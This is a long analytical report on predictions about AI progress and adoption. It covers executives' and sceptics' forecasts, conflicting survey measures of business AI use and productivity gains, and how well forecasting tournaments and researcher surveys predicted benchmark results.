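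The share of code written by AI could also depend on what is counted. If an agent writes 900 lines of throwaway tests for an online shop and an engineer writes the 100 lines that run its checkout, AI has written 90% of the code but little of what the shop depends on. Forecasters would need to know whether to count everything the AI wrote or only the code the company kept.

A 90% share would also affect programmers less than it sounds. Amodei said people would still have to specify what to build and decide on the design. If a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code, and AI takes over nine tenths of that without creating extra checking, the programmer saves 27% of the week. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the prediction could mean the loss of thousands of jobs, but that would require AI to take over much of the other 70% too, or companies to want no more software than before.

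### Marcus on the wall

Marcus titled his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", but in the text he wrote more cautiously that "we may already be running into scaling limits", perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He gave no deadline, though to his credit he named some measures on which larger models were starting to falter: toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

Anyone who said returns were diminishing was right if they meant only that each improvement costs more than the last. Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that ten times as much training compute cuts the loss by about 11%. If one such cut costs $1 million, the next costs $10 million and the one after that $100 million. But this had been true all along and was compatible with rapid progress, because companies kept spending more.

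The word "wall" suggests that progress on the things Marcus listed would soon slow sharply. This was wrong about reasoning. METR's time horizon rose about eightfold from GPT-3.5, released the same month as the essay, to GPT-4, released a year later. GPT-4 also reversed the downward trend on Hindsight Neglect. Common sense improved less evenly. In July 2023, Dhar found that ChatGPT still misread the sentence "the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small", taking "it" to mean the trophy.

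Marcus later gave the essay a different emphasis, telling Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that it was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. This fairly describes part of the essay, which argued for combining deep learning with programs that follow explicit rules. The claim about general intelligence is also much harder to refute, since every model released so far could be impressive and still fall short. Today's agents combine a language model with ordinary code and tools, so Marcus can reasonably claim some support for hybrids. But the language model is still a large neural network, and it improved far more than a reader of the essay would have expected.

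### The reports of a stall in late 2024

In November 2024, several news reports said that the leading companies' newest large models were improving less than their developers had hoped. Marcus's interviewer for Communications of the ACM said that several people in the field seemed to agree "we're hitting a period of diminishing returns with respect to LLMs" (large language models). Nobody gave a date or a number for the diminishing returns.

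The reports of a stall soon proved wrong about capability. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, improved more than twice as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index as earlier models had. The reports would have better described the year after GPT-4's release, when capability was flat.

The reports were mainly about pre-training, where the record is less clear. The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code shows no sign of a stall in 2024, but the models could have been on trend and still disappointed people who had hoped for more. To check this, outsiders would need to know what the developers expected before training.

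A slowdown in pre-training also needn't slow the whole field. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that giving a model more computing power when it answers can raise its capability, to some degree, without making the model larger. Someone who looked only at model size would have missed this gain. Suppose a model solves a hard maths problem on 30% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct answer. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes and many tasks have no such checker.

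### Incentives, mood and missing probabilities

Both sides had something to gain from being believed. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the agents and coding tools whose success their chief executives predicted, and in January 2025 OpenAI was trying to change its corporate structure so it could raise more capital. Marcus had spent much of his career arguing for hybrid AI and had founded two AI companies. These interests don't make the claims false, but an executive whose company needs investors has more reason to announce an exciting forecast than a dull one, so public forecasts aren't a fair sample of what insiders think.

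People also tended to drop the hedges when they repeated these claims. Amodei said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in a year, and Fortune wrote in a photo caption that week that it would be. Ten months later, Fortune misstated his deadline for the 90% figure as six to nine months, which would have given him until December. The title of Marcus's essay also left out the hedges in its text. A forecaster who scores predictions from headlines will often score claims that the predictors didn't make.

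People with opposing views could also see the same events as support. Marcus wrote in his newsletter that Altman was coming round to his position, citing a remark about a plateau and Altman's admission that nobody knew how GPT-5 would turn out. A reader objected that GPT-4 had been a significant advance. Amodei, in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, said that progress had been about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of a year or two would be good for a ten-year forecast, but it is several times the length of his three-to-six-month forecast for code.

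Such statements help track the mood of the industry, but speakers rarely say how likely they think an outcome is. Someone who says that agents "may" join the workforce could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance, and readers would plan quite differently for each. Four claims are also far too few to show whether vendors or sceptics predict better.

At the event in Washington, Amodei gave a probability of 70% or 80% that within about two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that a person can do remotely on a computer. That prediction was much broader than the one about code, to which the probability didn't apply.

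## How many companies use AI and what they gain

Executives' predictions and budgets show what companies hoped to gain from AI, but not how many use it or what they have gained. Even estimates of how many use it vary widely between surveys. In spring 2026, the US Census Bureau found that just under 20% of American businesses used AI, while the consulting firm McKinsey found that nearly 90% of organizations did. Both figures can be right, because the Bureau and McKinsey asked different people about different kinds of use.

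### Why the adoption figures differ

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In the round that ended on 3 May 2026, 19.8% said yes, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Ramp sells payment cards and bill-paying software to companies, so it has records of what its customers buy. It counts a business as an AI user in a given month if the business paid for an AI product that month. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 50.4% in March.

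McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), and nearly nine in ten said that their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of the respondents worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, so they don't represent the average business.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares the Census results with two other American surveys from November 2025. In one, workers reported whether they use generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) for their jobs. In the other, executives reported which of seven kinds of AI their firms use.

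| Source | Who counts | What counts as use | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses, each counting once | Any business function, in the past two weeks | Round ending 3 May 2026 | 19.8% |
| Allen, worker survey | US workers | Generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp | US businesses that pay through Ramp | Paying for an AI product that month | March 2026 | 50.4% |
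| Allen, executive survey | US firms, weighted by number of employees | Any of seven kinds of AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey | Organizations in 97 countries, weighted by national GDP | Regular use in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Suppose our shop manager pays for a month of ChatGPT in March, cancels, and uses the free version once in May. Ramp would count the shop as a user in March but not in May. The Census Bureau would count it in May only if that one use fell within the two weeks it asked about. JPMorganChase tracks small businesses' payments, and its *Understanding AI use by small businesses* defines an adopter as a firm that has ever paid for AI, so the shop would count as an adopter from March onward.

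Weighting matters because most firms are small but most people work for large ones. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees but employ only about 27% of workers, according to Allen. The 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56%.

Large firms also use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of the Census survey up to early October 2026. AI use was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% in every size group below 50. Combining these rates with Allen's shares gives an overall rate of about 23% when all firms count equally and about 34% when they are weighted by employment. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, which summarizes a paper by Census economists, reports a similar gap for the previous winter, when 18% of firms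 used AI, or 32% weighted by employment.

So weighting adds 11 to 14 points, but the gap between the Census and the executive survey in late 2025 was 60 points. Allen thinks the difference in samples and units is probably the biggest cause, but judging by these figures, the questions and the people answering them seem to matter more. An executive who would say no to a general question about AI might still tick "data processing using machine learning" on a list. When Allen counts only large language models, the executive figure falls from 78% to 54%. Senior leaders may also feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. Only 10% or 11% of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI, which is too few to close the gap.

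The worker survey gives a lower figure than the executive survey partly because it counts people rather than firms. If ten people at a firm of 1,000 use AI, the firm adds 1,000 people to the executive survey's weighted total but only ten to the worker survey's. In November 2025, 35% of all workers had used generative AI for their job at least once in the past week, but only 12% had used it every day.

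Ramp's figure could be too low or too high. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that payment records miss free tools and AI features inside other software, which would make the figure too low. But businesses that pay their bills through a young software company are probably more eager than average to adopt new software, which would make it too high. The upward bias seems to be much larger, since Ramp's share is more than twice the Census Bureau's even though its data leave out free use.

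Forecasters should use the Census survey for the share of American businesses that use AI. The worker survey is better for the share of people who use AI at work, and Allen treats the executive survey as an upper bound on how many workers have access to it.

### The Census series and its false jump

The Census Bureau first asked about AI in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, so its data can't show whether business use jumped in the first winter after it. Payment records from Ramp's customers cover that period. According to the St. Louis Fed, adoption among these customers jumped in the months after the release and has risen steadily since.

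The Census Bureau originally asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to ask about AI use in "any of its business functions", and the share immediately rose to about 17%.

The Bureau had interviewed respondents and found that many misunderstood the old question. Some thought it didn't apply to them because they didn't think their business produced goods or services. Others said no and then mentioned using AI for hiring or accounting, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The new question is therefore better, but its answers aren't comparable with the old ones.

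The table shows the result of joining the two series anyway. The figures from November 2025 come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which lists the national results for each round.

| Period | Question | Change in share | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to early October 2025 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% to about 10% | About 3 |
| Early October to mid-November 2025 | The wording changes | About 10% to 17.3% | About 60, if joined |
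| Mid-November 2025 to early October 2026 | Any business function | 17.3% to 24.6% | About 8 |

The false jump of about seven points in six weeks is as large as the real rise over the next 46 weeks. Someone who saw only the joined line might attribute the jump to an AI model released that autumn. The Bureau collected no data from 1 October to 13 November because of a government shutdown, and the resulting gap makes this mistake easier because it falls just where the question changed.

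The mistake of comparing answers to the old and new questions is worse for large firms. In September 2025, about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes to the old question, and a year later about 40% said yes to the new one, which makes it look as if use more than tripled. On the new wording alone, use rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October, a substantial but much smaller increase.

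Multiplying the old figures by a constant wouldn't make them comparable with the new ones. According to Allen, the new question raised measured adoption by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. This makes sense if many manufacturers used AI in their offices but not on the production line. The right multiplier therefore depends on the mix of uses, which could easily have changed between 2023 and 2025. To link the two series, the Bureau would have had to ask some businesses the old question and others the new one for a few months.

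Adoption sped up before the wording changed. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two connected straight lines to the old series and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around 25 August 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release. The Census Bureau had switched to a new sample of businesses two weeks earlier, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, and a small jump between samples could look like faster growth in this kind of model. But Allen's figures show a rise of 3.9 points over the following year, nearly all of it after the switch, so most of the acceleration was probably real.

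The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share was 24.6% in the last round with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. Any effect seems small so far, though two rounds are too few to be sure.

Businesses have predicted their own adoption of AI fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use it within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to be using it six months later, and 21% to 25% were using it from June to early November. They have been worse at predicting AI's effect on their workforce. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, about twice as many respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce as reported a year later that it had.

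### How heavily firms use it

An adoption rate counts a firm that spends $16 per employee a month on AI the same as one that spends $10,000. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in October 2026. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee that month, firms in the top 10% spent $801, and the top 1% spent a median of $10,200.

If 1% of firms spend the top figure, 9% spend the middle one and the rest spend the median, the average is about $190 per employee a month, or $2,300 a year. Almost no firm spends close to that average. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and the heaviest spenders are mostly venture-backed technology and finance firms.

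Typical firms use AI for much simpler tasks. Tabarrok reports that among businesses in the Census survey that used generative AI, 85% named writing or editing documents and email among their biggest uses, and only 13% named coding. Of the firms using AI, 64% said they had changed nothing about the business to use it, while 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills.

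Use also varies among people who do the same job. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers about their tasks and found that people in many occupations used generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers did. A company could therefore report that it uses AI even if most of its staff do not.

### What firms say they gained

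*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. But 89% of executives said that it had not affected their firm's productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and more than 90% said the same about employment.

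The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. They also expected it to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, so about half of the productivity gain would come from having fewer workers. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25% over the three years.

These are modest expectations for a technology people often compare to electricity, and they may reflect the executives' own experience with AI. More than two thirds of them used it regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Employees disagreed with the executives about jobs and expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

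Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, reports somewhat higher figures from a later version of the survey. In it, 78% of firms now use AI, and executives credit it with 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year so far and expect 0.6 points a year over the next three years. If only a tenth of firms have seen any effect, as in the earlier version, an average gain of 0.6% over three years implies gains of roughly 6% at those firms.

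American executives in the later version expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year, close to the average from Ramp's records. For a firm with sales of $250,000 per employee, a 0.6% gain is worth $1,500 per employee in annual sales, only part of which is profit, so the firm would be losing money on AI so far. If the expected gains materialized, they would add another $4,500 or so in annual sales per employee after three years. Whether that would cover the cost depends on the firm's margins and how its AI spending changed.

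McKinsey's respondents were more positive. According to Benaich, 37% credited AI with at least some positive effect on their organization's earnings before interest and taxes. Even a $10,000 saving at a billion-dollar company would qualify, and the answer depends on the respondent's guess about what the company would have earned without AI. Eight in ten said AI had improved their own productivity, but the programmers in METR's first trial also thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

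In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Federal Reserve economists and their colleagues (Baslandze, Edwards et al., 2026) asked executives about productivity and also found that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand for the firm's products rather than from cutting costs. This could help explain the lag, because a better product may take a year or two to raise sales, whereas a smaller wage bill appears in the accounts at once.

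Evidence on jobs is mixed. In the Census survey of winter 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it and 2.0% said AI had reduced it. But Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, linked Ramp's payment records to workforce data for more than 21,000 firms and found that firms that adopt AI grow employment by 10%. AI may not have caused that growth, because firms choose when to adopt it, and a firm that has just raised money may both buy AI and hire people. The Census survey may understate AI's effect, because a manager may not notice that AI is the reason a vacancy stayed empty.

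The best records on individual workers come from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect, such as software development, teaching and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%.

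This is stronger evidence than an executive's impression, because the pay and hours come from administrative records and the sample is large. But workers' output may have changed even though their pay hadn't. A teacher who plans lessons in less time, for example, still gets the same salary. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, when most people had chatbots rather than agents.

### The claim that 95% got no return

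*The GenAI Divide* (2025) claimed that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. The report came from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for AI agents. News stories in August 2025 described the finding slightly differently, saying that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They counted a specialized AI tool as a success only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The table shows the share of organizations that reached each stage.

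| Stage | General chatbots | Specialized AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organization outside the bottom right cell, including the 40% that never looked into a specialized tool and another 40% that looked but didn't try one. Only 20% ran a pilot. On these figures, 15% of organizations ran a pilot that failed and 5% ran one that succeeded. The success rate among pilots was therefore one in four, which isn't good but is well above one in twenty.

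The headline also leaves out general chatbots, which 40% of organizations had put into use. That makes it hard to justify saying that everyone outside the 5% got "no return", though it doesn't establish that the chatbots paid for themselves.

Critics objected that the report never shows how its interviews led to the 95% figure. The sample is also small, as 5% of 52 organizations is only two or three. Even if NANDA had picked the 52 at random and found three successes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%, and people who attend AI sessions at conferences are not a random sample. NANDA also had an interest in finding that existing tools fall short, because the report recommends agents that remember and learn, which is close to what NANDA works on.

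I would not use the 95% figure for anything. The executive survey is much better evidence for a weaker version of the claim, since 89% of executives at thousands of firms saw no effect on productivity. The share reporting some benefit rises as the test gets easier to pass, from 5% for a marked and lasting effect of a specialized tool, to 11% for any effect on productivity, to 37% for any effect on earnings.

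### Why AI has hardly changed national productivity

National productivity, measured as output per hour worked, has picked up recently in the United States, and some people credit AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Orrell reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, also finds no acceleration in the AI era after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Slok finds that revenue per worker and profit margins have risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Meanwhile, the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that firms increasingly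 credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors.

Small national effects are compatible with the large gains in some controlled trials. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

national gain = share of workers using AI × share of their work it affects × time saved on that work

In late 2025, about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. If it affects two hours of their 40-hour week (5%) and cuts the time for that work by a quarter, the overall gain is 0.41 × 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.5%. Spread over three years, that is a little under 0.2 percentage points a year, about what executives report. This assumes that workers use all the saved time productively.

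By the same calculation, if 80% of workers used AI for work that takes up a quarter of their week, with the same saving on each task, the gain would be 5%. The result could therefore change quickly even if the models didn't improve, although better models would be one reason for people to use them more.

### Are the gains late, or just small?

One explanation for the weak results is that firms have to reorganize before a new technology makes them more productive, as factories did with electricity. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, adds that official statistics understate productivity in the early years. Firms put time and money into new processes and training, which the statistics mostly don't count as output.

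Suppose our shop has 20 staff and sells $2 million worth of goods a year, or $100,000 per person. Two of them spend a year rebuilding the returns process around an AI agent, and sales fall to $1.8 million. Measured productivity drops to $90,000 per person, but this leaves out the new process, which may be worth more than the lost sales. The next year the two return to their old jobs, the new process raises sales to $2.2 million, and productivity reaches $110,000 per person. Measured growth that year is 22%, though the shop is only 10% more productive than before the project. On a chart, productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

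Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow change for related reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption depends on how fast people, organizations and institutions can change, so they expect it to take decades even if the models improve quickly. On this view, productivity needn't jump when benchmark scores do.

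The other explanation is that the gains really are small. Most firms use AI to write emails and summarize documents, and doing this faster may not be worth much. Real jobs need context and reliability that agents still often lack, and checking the agents' work takes time. Most executives expect only a modest improvement over the next three years, which fits this explanation, although people who have never reorganized a firm around AI may not know what it would bring.

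The Census finding that 64% of AI-using firms changed nothing to use it supports the idea that firms haven't yet reorganized around AI as factories had to for electricity. But it counts against the J-curve as an explanation of today's statistics, because a firm that changes nothing isn't making large hidden investments that lower its measured productivity. So at most firms, the gains so far are probably as small as they look. It is still unclear how much larger they would be if the firms reorganized.

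Researchers could answer this by following the same firms for several years. The Census Bureau already knows which firms built new workflows and which changed nothing, and it could link those answers to their later sales and payrolls. If the gains depend on reorganizing, the firms with new workflows should start out level with the others or slightly behind, then pull further ahead each year. If AI's gains are simply small, the gap should stay small. Well-managed firms are more likely both to reorganize and to grow anyway, so the comparison would have to account for how fast each firm was growing before. Better still, researchers could run a trial in which they offer a few hundred firms help redesigning their work around AI, choose half at random to get it first, and compare the two groups' sales per employee two or three years later.

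Firms' records of what they spend on reorganizing, including staff time, would help too. Without them, anyone can explain a disappointing year as the low point of the productivity J-curve. The worker surveys could also track how many hours people use AI as well as whether they use it. If those hours tripled and output per worker stayed flat for several years, the case for small gains would be much stronger. If the hours barely grew, slow adoption would be the better explanation, and the size of the eventual gain would remain unknown.

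Executives expect AI to add 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. National statistics alone are unlikely to show soon whether they are right, because that growth can change by more than 0.6 points when a recession ends or an industry's prices change. A forecaster would learn more by asking the same executives again in 2029 and checking their answers against their firms' accounts.

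## How well forecasters predicted AI progress

Executives' productivity forecasts will take years to check, but several groups made forecasts about AI between 2021 and 2026 that can already be checked. These are better evidence of foresight than interviews, because the forecasters chose a number before they knew the result. Most of them expected too little progress on tests of AI ability, though they expected too much on some other subjects.

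### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and offered $5,000 in prizes per question.

Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH is a set of problems from high-school maths competitions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's blog, compares the forecasts with the results.

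| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their forecasts were more accurate on the other two benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected at recognizing actions in videos, and somewhat slower at recognizing images altered to fool the model.

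The MATH forecast was far too low partly because Google published the 50% result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the best score at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been slightly too high.

Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, so some of their ranges may have been narrower than they wanted. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a separate forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50% even by 2026.

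The early evidence was misleading. The team that made MATH, which included Steinhardt, had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. Google then trained a large model further on mathematical text and had it write out its working. Few people had tried this approach on MATH by 2021, so the published scores were a poor guide to what was possible.

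Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and did much better. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result, 86.4%, fell at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right but again missed badly on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5%. That was lower than the roughly 74% Steinhardt had estimated would result from just combining two published advances.

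### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

Each forecast gave a probability for every possible value, so Prieto could check where in the forecast distribution the actual result fell. If forecasters have no bias, about a tenth of the results should fall in the lowest tenth of their forecast distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on. Over all 69 questions, the results fit this pattern.

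Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and these errors offset each other in the overall result. Forecasters may also have overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices, but that error was small enough to be due to chance.

Prieto is wary of concluding that AI was improving faster than attention to it was growing, because some of the other questions had little to do with AI. One set concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers published in six months can depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing.

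When the forecasts were too high, they were often much too high. If forecasts are well calibrated, results below the median fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as they fall below the 10th. In this tournament, they fell below the 10th more often than between the 10th and 50th. Forecasts for about two years ahead were at least as accurate as those for under a year, which suggests that the forecasters had trouble with the subject itself rather than with distant dates.

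AI forecasters had not always underestimated progress. An analysis of 64 earlier Metaculus questions, published in July 2021, found weak evidence that people had expected progress to be faster than it was.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects) and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made most of their forecasts between July and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

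The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

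Better language models caused all four results, so the superforecasters' misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Multiplying their four probabilities gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes the results were unrelated.

The experts may have given higher numbers because they understood AI better or because they were generally optimistic about their own field. The climate questions give some reason to suspect optimism. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts predicted faster progress, which made them more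 accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. That forecast is still unresolved, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

### Why trend lines beat the forecasters

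Superforecasters and experts were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, though, they didn't beat either of two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

This result depends heavily on which questions the organizers asked. Suppose our shop manager lists nineteen possible mishaps for next year, such as a fire or a burglary, and gives each a 20% chance. The manager also gives a 40% chance that an AI agent will be handling refunds on its own by December. None of the mishaps happens, but the agent does take over refunds.

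A common penalty for a forecast is

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The manager's penalty is 0.04 for each mishap and 0.36 for the agent, or 1.12 in all. A colleague who gives every event a 0% chance, on the grounds that nothing ever changes, has no penalty for the mishaps and 1 for the agent, so the colleague wins. If the list had contained only nine mishaps, the manager's total would have been 0.72 and the manager would have won with exactly the same forecasts.

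The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the tournament had many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and about quantities that change slowly. Both rules do well on such questions, but assuming no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

Extending a trend also requires enough past results to establish one. In 2021, MATH had only a few published results, and a line through them would have risen slowly. The rule would probably have missed the jump of 2022 by as much as the forecasters did. It works much better on measures with long records, such as METR's time horizons, though the forecaster still has to decide how far back to start the trend.

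### How ChatGPT's first year moved expert opinion

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about when they expect AI to reach various milestones. The forecasts in the 2016 survey were reasonably accurate. Progress in games and robotics was slower than the researchers expected, while progress in language and programming was faster.

The researchers did worse in mid-2022, when they predicted that AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months, in Planned Obsolescence's judgment. Part of the error may have come from not knowing what existing models could do. OpenAI was already selling models close to the one behind ChatGPT that summer, and many researchers had probably never asked one for an essay.

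Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in autumn 2023 and reported the answers of 2,778 researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked about the most advanced milestone in two ways. For each version, the table gives the year by which the researchers collectively saw a 50% chance of reaching it.

| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
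| Machines can fully take over every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, but the expected wait fell by a little over a third in both cases, from 38 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 to 93 for occupations.

In 2023 the researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task. The two dates should have been nearly the same, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. Changing the wording moved the forecast by more than ChatGPT's first year did. People may think of software when they read "task", and of surgeons or plumbers when they read "occupation".

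Researchers' answers implied earlier dates when Grace's team asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% than when it asked for the chance by a given year.

ChatGPT may not have caused the whole shift between the surveys. GPT-4 also came out in between, and the 2023 survey covered authors from more conferences and journals. But the forecasts had barely moved in the previous six years, and such a sudden shift is hard to explain without the new models. Some well-known researchers described the same change in their own views. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, said in 2023 that the progress had "completely caught me off guard".

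### The 2025 survey

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey on social media or through AI Digest's newsletter. They tended to be early in their careers and to expect fast progress. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The researchers Grace surveyed had put that milestone in 2047.

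| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
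| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, one was 7 points too high, and two were 13 and 20 points too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it had recorded the result as 66.3%, but a later correction doubled the error.

Some forecasters assumed that Cybench would stay difficult and paid little attention to how fast scores were already rising. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

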